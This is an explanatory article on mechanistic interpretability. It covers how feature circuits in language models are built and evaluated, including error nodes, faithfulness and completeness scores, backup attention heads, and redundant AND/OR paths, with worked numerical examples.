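# Completeness of feature circuits and the share of model behavior left to error terms

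## What is a feature circuit, and why does it contain error terms?

A feature circuit explains one behavior of a neural network, usually a language model, as the combined effect of a small number of internal parts that people can describe in words. These parts, called features, are directions in the network's internal activity that a second network has learned to pick out, such as one that is active on plural nouns or on Polish surnames. The circuit is a graph that ends at the model's output. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly one feature affects another. Work on feature circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct a trained network's computation from the numbers inside it.

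Features do not reproduce the model's activity exactly. Researchers who want the circuit to match the model add the difference as extra nodes, called error nodes. An error node affects the output like any other node, but nobody can say what it represents. If error nodes account for most of the behavior, a circuit can match the model perfectly and still explain little.

### The model as a graph

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Almost all are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then change that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at a verb can depend on a noun several words back. The MLP sublayer works on each token's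 vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are called neurons.

Both sublayers add to the vector and never overwrite it. Leaving out the indices for layer and token, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

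x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier sublayers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, because contributions add up and the output of any component can therefore influence any later component, even one many layers further on. That makes the whole model a graph, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for a behavior. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

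The best choice of nodes for this graph is not obvious. Attention heads and whole MLP sublayers are the coarse choice, and the five models that Li and Subramani studied each have between 234 and 1,188 of them. Circuits at this level are not very specific to their tasks. With one of the two circuit-finding methods Li and Subramani used, knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out the circuits of other tasks did. Neurons are much finer, at 229,376 to 350,208 per model, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Circuit Tracing*, a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons,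 so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

This premise is now in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Feature circuits developed from the older view, which is why they contain error terms.

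### Three kinds of dictionary

If concepts are spread across neurons, one remedy is to train a second network that represents the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set, called a dictionary. Three kinds of dictionary matter for circuits, and they differ in what they reconstruct.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector at one place in the model and reconstructs it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations that pushes most of them to zero on any given input. An SAE with more features active at once can reconstruct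 the vector better, but people find the result harder to interpret, so researchers accept some error to keep the number of active features small.

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP sublayer and reconstructs its output. Its training loss, in the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z is the list of its feature activations, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The reason for the change of target is practical. An SAE feature is typically a mixture of a great many neurons, so anyone who wants to follow it through an MLP has to account for all of those neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder steps over the MLP altogether. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to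 the output. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and the dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 of each from a 410-million-parameter model, the raters found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

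A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but each feature contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, chose this design because it simplifies circuits by letting one feature replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that CLTs are generally sparser at a given level of reconstruction error, but take more compute to train and need more memory, and that per-layer transcoders can serve the same purpose.

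### The error term

Take an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂. Marks and colleagues write the relation between them as

x = x̂ + ε(x), with x̂ = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation on this input (zero for nearly all features), and b is a constant vector. The error term ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. In their SAEs, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of x.

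As an invented example, suppose x = (2.0, 1.1, 0.3), b is zero, and two features are active, one along the first axis with activation 1.9 and one along the second with activation 1.0. The reconstruction is then x̂ = (1.9, 1.0, 0), and the error term is ε = x − x̂ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). The squared length of ε is 0.11, which is about 2% of the squared length of x, 5.30.

If researchers pass on x̂ alone, every later layer receives a slightly wrong input, and the mistakes can compound. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with an 18-layer model, replacing the output of every MLP with its CLT reconstruction. With their largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident. If researchers pass on x̂ + ε instead, later layers receive exactly x, and the output does not change. Circuits therefore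 include error terms as nodes, so that the graph describes the model itself and each effect on the output comes from either a feature or an error.

This exact match follows from defining ε as x − x̂, so it would hold for any dictionary. If a dictionary always returned zero, ε would equal x, and the circuit would still match the model exactly, with the whole effect in the error nodes. Only the division of the effect between features and errors shows how much the features explain.

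### Measuring what a node does

To divide up an effect, researchers need a number that stands for the behavior. This is the task metric, m. Marks and colleagues study whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and after "The teacher" they take

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The value m equals the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", because each log probability is its logit minus the same constant, which cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 8% and "are" 1%. Then m = ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08, and the negative sign means the singular verb is more probable.

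The next step is to disturb a node and see how m moves. Ablation means replacing the node's activation with something else, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs only a single input, but zero may be a value that the node rarely takes.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs from the task. This keeps what all the inputs have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and removes what distinguishes one input from another.
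- Patching sets it to the value it takes on another input. For "The teacher" the natural partner is "The teachers", which differs only in number.

The change in the metric is the node's indirect effect. For a node a and a pair of inputs,

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

If patching in a plural-noun feature from "The teachers" changes the probabilities after "The teacher" to 4% for "is" and 3% for "are", the metric rises to ln(3/4) ≈ −0.29, and the feature's indirect effect is about 1.79.

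Computing each indirect effect exactly takes one run of the model per node, which is too slow for circuits with many thousands of candidates. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each node's activation by the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes with that activation. This takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the clean and patched values, which is more accurate when m changes nonlinearly. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten points because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

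The same estimate applies to error terms, and it shows why an error's size is a poor guide to its importance. If the gradient of m at the earlier vector x = (2.0, 1.1, 0.3) is (1, 0, 10), the metric is very sensitive to the third coordinate. The gradient estimate is then that setting the first feature to zero lowers m by 1.9, setting the second to zero has no effect, and setting ε to zero lowers m by 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.1. The error term accounts for only 2% of the squared length of x but 62% of the estimated effect. This example is contrived, but dictionary training does not rule out such a case, because the reconstruction loss treats all directions alike and the task metric does not.

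### Task circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers build two objects out of these pieces. The first, a task circuit, describes a behavior over many examples. Marks and colleagues estimate the indirect effect of every feature and every error term on each example, average over the examples, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold. Their circuit for choosing between "do" and "does" after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like" has 86 nodes at a fairly strict threshold, including error nodes. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, some detect the phrase that separates subject from verb, and some promote singular or plural verb forms.

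An average over many examples may describe few of them individually. Li and Subramani tested this by building a separate circuit from the top 10% of nodes for each of 1,000 examples per task, then collecting the nodes that recurred in at least half of the examples. The recurring nodes covered a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit when the nodes were attention heads and MLP sublayers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. They also report preliminary evidence that using features as nodes does not solve the problem.

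An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it avoids averaging. Ameisen and colleagues replace each MLP with its CLT reconstruction plus the error term for that prompt, and hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed at the values they took on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge is one such contribution, equal to the activation of the source times a fixed weight. The nodes are token embeddings, features, error nodes and output logits. Hanna and Ameisen give an example from the open model Qwen-3 14B. On a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is", the model continues with "an", and the graph contains features for "accountant" that feed features promoting "an", so the model has apparently settled on the noun before it writes the article.

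In the task circuits of Marks and colleagues, error nodes can have incoming edges, so a researcher can at least find out which features feed into them. Error nodes in an attribution graph have no incoming edges, so any path traced backward from the output stops when it reaches one, and the researcher can't tell which words of the prompt contributed to it. The exact match between the rewritten model's output and the original's also has limits. It holds only for the one prompt, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that identical outputs do not guarantee that the rewritten model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

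Researchers also measure the two objects differently. For a task circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For an attribution graph, they calculate how much of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Both measurements aim to show what share of a behavior is explained by the part that people can read.

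## How much of the behavior survives when only the circuit is kept?

The most direct test of a task circuit is to ablate everything outside it and run the model on the task again. Researchers call the share of the model's performance that survives the circuit's faithfulness. Marks and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the task metric, such as the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Each term is an average over a set of test inputs:

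- m(M) is the average for the intact model M.
- m(C) is the average when the model computes the nodes of the circuit C as usual and every other node has its mean value.
- m(∅) is the average when every node has its mean value, which amounts to keeping an empty circuit.

Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3. Ablating everything lowers the score by 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. The circuit restores 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 of that, so its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

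The fully ablated model is the zero point because it can score above zero without using the input. Its nodes still carry whatever the inputs have in common, and it may favor one form of the verb. Suppose it favors the singular by 1.0 on every input, and three quarters of the test sentences have singular subjects. It then scores +1.0 on those sentences and −1.0 on the others, which gives the average of 0.5 used in the example. If researchers divided m(C) by m(M), an empty circuit would appear to account for 0.5/4.0, or 12.5%, of the behavior. Subtracting m(∅) from the numerator and denominator gives the empty circuit a score of 0 and the intact model a score of 1.

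The order of the two verbs in m doesn't affect faithfulness, because swapping them changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator. Scores are averaged before the division, so a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 without matching the model on any sentence. This happens, for example, if the intact model scores 4.0 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 7.0 on one and 1.0 on the other.

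### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

The reference experiment for feature circuits dates from 2024, when Marks and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits for four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M:

| Task | Example input | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
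| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The data consist of pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues used some pairs to find the circuits and held back others to test them. The nodes in a circuit could be features or error terms of their SAEs.

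They ablated each node by setting it to its average at the same token position. This is possible because the sentences in a task follow a template, so the subject is always in the same position. A feature that is active on plural nouns is then set to a value between those it has for singular and plural subjects. This preserves the information that a noun is there but removes its number, which is the only thing the task depends on.

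Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only for the part of the circuit in layers 2 through 5 of the six-layer model, where the first layer is layer 0. Nodes in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain words that were not in the sentences used to find the circuit. A node that responds to "athlete" may be important in one set and never active in the other. Leaving out the early layers prevents this difference from lowering the circuit's score, but the scores then provide no evidence about the part of the circuit that turns individual words into a representation of singular or plural.

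Marks and colleagues lowered the threshold for a node's average effect step by step, which produced a series of larger circuits, and computed a faithfulness score for each. They did the same with neurons as nodes. The version published in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with roughly 30 times as many parameters, for which they used ready-made SAEs.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
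| Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

The 2024 version reports feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes for Pythia-70M. Neuron circuits needed about 15 times as many nodes in the small model and about 100 times as many in the larger one. Feature circuits also grew much more slowly than the model did, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

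The comparison with neurons favors features because some nodes in a feature circuit are error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison unfair, and they found that deleting the residual stream's error nodes severely limits how faithful a circuit can be. The neuron figures are also in dispute, since Arora and colleagues later needed only about 100 MLP neurons to control the model's behavior on the same benchmark.

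### What the annotated circuit leaves out

Even a highly faithful circuit is useful as an explanation only if someone can read it, which means inspecting its features one at a time. To keep that work manageable, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a small circuit with faithfulness just above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models.

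In the earlier example, a faithfulness of 0.21 corresponds to m = 0.5 + 0.21 × 3.5 ≈ 1.2. Since m is a difference of log probabilities, such a circuit makes the correct verb e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as probable as the wrong one, while the intact model makes it e^4 ≈ 55 times as probable. The circuit could therefore still pick the right verb, but by a much smaller margin. Faithfulness measures the strength of the preference for the correct verb, so accuracy can be high even when faithfulness is low.

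In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explain most of the performance on average across the four tasks, while the 86 nodes in the annotated circuit explain a fifth of the performance on just one of them. This difference suggests that the annotated circuit's task, agreement across a relative clause, takes more nodes than the average task.

The annotated nodes form an understandable algorithm. In both models, the features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms both directly and through the features that detect the relative clause, which carry the number to the end of the clause, where the verb comes next. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends.

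The annotated circuit covers only the strongest nodes. Lowering the threshold would raise the coverage, but it would add nodes with smaller and smaller effects, each of which also needs a description. A faithfulness of 0.21 doesn't distinguish between two explanations for the missing four fifths of the behavior: many weak nodes that do the same things as the annotated ones, or a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

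### Scores above 1 and below 0

Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1 because some nodes in a model make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model.

In the same example, the intact model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. We assume for simplicity that the effects of nodes add up. If the nodes that favor the correct answer contribute +5.0 and those that oppose it contribute −1.5, the intact model's score is 0.5 + 5.0 − 1.5 = 4.0. A circuit with only the favorable nodes scores 5.5, so its faithfulness is 5.0/3.5 ≈ 1.43. A circuit with only the opposing nodes scores −1.0, so its faithfulness is −1.5/3.5 ≈ −0.43.

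*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind. Its nodes are attention heads rather than features, but the arithmetic is the same. Gao and Gao gave language models a list of sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and then a new sentence to label. Their metric, the margin, is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 1,152 attention heads, they identified heads that copy the label of similar sentences to the output, and 24 heads, which they call brakes, that push against whichever label came last. Ablating the brakes nearly tripled the margin but also biased the model toward the most recent label.

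To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Gao and Gao kept the circuit's heads and replaced every other head's output at the final token with that head's output on another prompt. They tested a circuit of 79 heads and a later one of 189 heads, using two pairs of labels. The faithfulness scores below come from putting their margins into the formula.

| | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
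|---|---|---|
| Margin, intact model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Margin, no heads kept | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Margin, 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Margin, 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Faithfulness, 79-head circuit | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness, 189-head circuit | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The 189-head circuit scores more than twice as high as the intact model on the metric. Random sets of heads from the same layers score about 0.07 and −0.03, so the high score doesn't come merely from keeping 189 heads. Gao and Gao traced the high score to the heads they had left out. Replacing the omitted heads in layers 20–27 and 28–35 raised the margin because, on balance, those heads also lower it. Only the omitted heads in the first 20 layers still contributed to the correct answer.

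Gao and Gao conclude that their circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable if the goal is to find enough heads to produce the correct label. But the circuit doesn't fully explain why the intact model has a margin of 0.55 rather than 1.44, because it omits much of what lowers the margin. Its faithfulness of 2.3 is further from the ideal value of 1 than the 0 of an empty circuit. The test also covers only the last step of the task, because Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final token and the model processed all the earlier examples with every head in place.

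### One number for many circuit sizes

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on its size, which the researcher chooses. This makes it hard to compare methods for finding circuits, since one may do better at 100 nodes and another at 1,000. In *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore summarize the whole curve of faithfulness against size. They use the formula of Marks and colleagues but ablate by patching in values from a paired input instead of mean values.

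They argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts of a model that help it perform a task. The other is to find every part that has an effect on the task, helpful or not. Their benchmark has a separate score for each goal. If C_k is the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a share k of the model's edges, and f is its faithfulness, then

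CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is ideal. Mueller and colleagues approximate both by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

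Suppose a cautious method finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.8 at all sizes up to half of the edges, and 1 above that. Its CPR is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and its CMD is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A second method overshoots, with a faithfulness of 1.4 up to half of the edges and 1 above that, so its CPR is 1.2 and its CMD is 0.2. The overshooting method ranks first on CPR but second on CMD.

CMD and CPR can disagree only when a curve rises above 1. For methods whose curves stay at or below 1, |1 − f| equals 1 − f, so CMD is 1 − CPR and the two scores give the same ranking.

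*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the intact model. Its CMD averaged about 0.92, against about 0.24 for the paper's method. Empty circuits at every size would get a CMD of about 1, so by CMD, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits were hardly closer to the model's behavior than no circuit at all.

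In the original benchmark, whose circuits consist of attention heads and MLP sublayers, random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which estimates each edge's effect with integrated gradients, had a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22. Mueller and colleagues were surprised that measuring each edge's effect exactly did not always do better. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On this task, the exact method had a CMD of 0.49 in the model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, compared with 0.02 for the estimate. The exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its worse result. They also point out that both methods consider one edge at a time, while the faithfulness test ablates many edges together. The combined effect need not be the sum of the separate effects.

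CMD is meant for judging whether a method finds every part with an effect, but it doesn't always favor methods that do. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that identifies strong opposing nodes will include them in its small circuits, where they lower faithfulness and raise CMD. In the additive example, a circuit with half of the favorable effect and none of the opposing effect scores 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0, for a faithfulness of 0.71. Adding all the opposing nodes lowers the score to 1.5 and the faithfulness to 0.29. To minimize CMD, a method would have to leave out the opposing nodes until the favorable ones had raised faithfulness above 1. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which nodes oppose the answer.

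Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Because k runs on a linear scale, circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges make up 80% of the range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that circuits of 1–2% count for no more than circuits of 50–51%, a size at which almost any ranking of nodes has recovered the behavior. They compare two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the early curve, even very small circuits recover much of the behavior. In the late curve, circuits with less than about 1% of the nodes recover nothing, and larger ones overshoot, with faithfulness above 1. The late curve scores better on CPR, at 1.01 against 0.94, and slightly better on CMD, where lower is better, at 0.05 against 0.06. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over a logarithmic scale of sizes, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as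 much as the step from 10% to 100%. On this score the early curve does better, at 0.76 against 0.59.

The choice of scale matters even more for feature circuits. The SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70M contain about 590,000 features, so the 86 nodes that Marks and colleagues annotated are about 0.015% of them, well below 0.1%, the smallest size in the benchmark.

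## What remains when the circuit is removed?

To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model. They also run the opposite test: they ablate the circuit, keep everything else and see how well the model still does the task. If it does well, part of the mechanism must lie outside the circuit. Papers usually report the result as the circuit's "completeness", but that word has three meanings in the literature:

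| Measure | What it captures | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness gap | The difference between the circuit and the full model after researchers remove the same nodes from both | 0 |
| Complement score | The share of performance that survives when researchers ablate the circuit | 0 |
| Graph completeness score | The share of inputs to an attribution graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each receiving node's influence on the output | 1 |

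A "completeness" of 0.1 is therefore good for a task circuit but bad for an attribution graph. The graph completeness score is calculated from the graph's edge weights without ablating the circuit, so it has little in common with the other two measures besides the name.

### The incompleteness gap

The oldest of the three measures comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The correct answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The metric F is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over many sentences. The intact model scores 3.56, and the circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues found scores 87% of that.

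They argued that a complete circuit should match the model even after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the nodes in the circuit C, the incompleteness gap

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without the nodes in K and M∖K is the full model without them. In the running example, the circuit scores 3.3 and the intact model 4.0. Suppose that removing three particular nodes lowers the circuit's score to 1.0 but the model's only to 3.8. The gap for those three nodes is 2.8, which means that something outside the circuit can do their work.

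Nobody can check every subset, because a circuit with n nodes has 2ⁿ of them. For the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated, that is about 8 × 10²⁵. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways:

- They chose ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads with the same function.
- They built ten subsets by a greedy search, which chose nodes one at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

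The random subsets and the classes of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

A simpler circuit that lacked some of the known heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random subsets and classes of heads was enough to reveal large gaps in it. A greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A small gap on sampled subsets is therefore weak evidence of completeness, because a harder search may find a much larger one.

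In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván point out another problem with the definition. K can be the empty set, which makes the gap |F(C) − F(M)|, so every unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, whether or not it lacks anything. In one of their examples, a node A does the task perfectly, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit made of A and the +1 node gives wrong outputs and fails the test. Deleting the +1 node makes the circuit complete under the definition, because A alone passes.

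### The complement score

Marks and colleagues replace the search over subsets with a single ablation. They set every node in the circuit to its mean, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compute the faithfulness of what is left:

complement score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose that in the running example the model scores 1.2 without the circuit. The complement score is then (1.2 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the performance remains when the circuit is removed.

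The numerator of the complement score is the incompleteness gap when K is the whole circuit. In that case C∖K is empty and the gap is |0.5 − 1.2| = 0.7. Computing the score takes only one ablation, but this checks just one of the 2ⁿ subsets, so it cannot reveal a mismatch that appears only when part of the circuit is missing.

### Why keeping and removing are different tests

The removal test is useful because the effects of nodes often aren't additive. If they were, the complement score would always be 1 minus the faithfulness, as it is in the running example (0.2 and 0.8), and the test would provide no new information.

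Three toy models each have two paths from input to output. All three score 4.0 when intact and 0.5 when fully ablated, and they differ only in how the paths combine. The circuit under test contains one path, so its complement contains the other.

| How the paths combine | Circuit alone | Complement alone | Faithfulness | Complement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either path is enough (OR) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
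| Each path adds half | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both paths are necessary (AND) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR model, the circuit has perfect faithfulness although it omits one of the two paths. Removing the circuit changes nothing because the other path does the whole task, so the omission is visible in the complement score of 1. In the AND model, removing one path destroys the behavior, which gives a perfect complement score of 0, but keeping only that path restores none of the behavior. The omission is therefore visible only in the faithfulness score. A circuit with both paths passes both tests in all three models.

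The sum of the two scores roughly indicates how a circuit interacts with the rest of the model. A sum well above 1 suggests redundancy, and a sum well below 1 suggests that the circuit and its complement depend on each other. A sum near 1 is harder to interpret, because redundancy in one place can offset dependence in another.

### Backup components

Redundancy is common in real models. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup name movers and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness to damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation between attention layers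 in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Unlike a path in the OR model, a backup does less while the primary component is working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply a standard example of this from the philosophy of causation to circuits. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. The bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw, so someone who compares the two outcomes may wrongly conclude that her throw did nothing.

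In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the score fell by a further 0.57.

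Backup components can mislead researchers who rank components by removing them separately. Using this method, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the primary ones, which makes the backups appear more important. When they also held other heads fixed to prevent them from compensating, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

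Gong and colleagues prove that any score based on one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% by chance.

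They then added their top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups and measured its incompleteness. Their version of the gap compares how much the circuit and the model each lose when the name movers are gone:

|(F(M) − F(M∖K)) − (F(C) − F(C∖K))|

This cancels any difference from before the removal, so it avoids the objection about the empty set. The added heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. A cruder method, which ranks heads only by their effect after the removal, gave a smaller gap of 0.18. But it was much worse at identifying the known backups, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right nodes.

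The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measurement of how much each head compensates, in twelve test cases covering four mechanisms. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12.

Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against including backups in a circuit. The choice depends on the circuit's purpose. An explanation of the intact model's output can leave out an idle backup, because the backup contributes nothing to that output. Someone who wants to switch off a behavior, or predict what an edit to the model will do, has to know about the backup.

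### Finding redundant paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why standard methods overlook redundancy. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where the inputs to an ADDER gate contribute separately, as in the middle row of the table of toy models. They then consider two ways of testing an edge:

- Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one edge's activation with its value on a corrupted input. This reveals every edge of an AND gate, because the gate fails without any one of them. It reveals no edge of an OR gate, because the others are still active.
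- Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted input and restores one edge to its normal value. This reveals every edge of an OR gate, because one is enough to activate it. It reveals no edge of an AND gate, because the others are still corrupted.

Chen and colleagues classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both tests do.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising. Of these, the ones that estimate each edge's effect with gradients miss OR gates entirely, while the ones that delete edges one at a time keep a single edge of each OR gate, because the last edge becomes essential once the others are gone. The order of deletion determines which edge remains, so repeated runs can produce different circuits for the same task.

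The faithfulness and removal tests therefore require different edges. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all AND and ADDER edges but only one edge per OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains all OR and ADDER edges but only one edge per AND gate. As a result, the smallest circuit that passes one test tends to fail the other.

Chen and colleagues checked the classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is almost true by definition, since noising had already failed to find those edges. The gates in the indirect object circuit are more informative. OR gates there almost always join heads with the same function, while AND gates usually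 join heads with different functions, even though the classification used no information about what the heads do.

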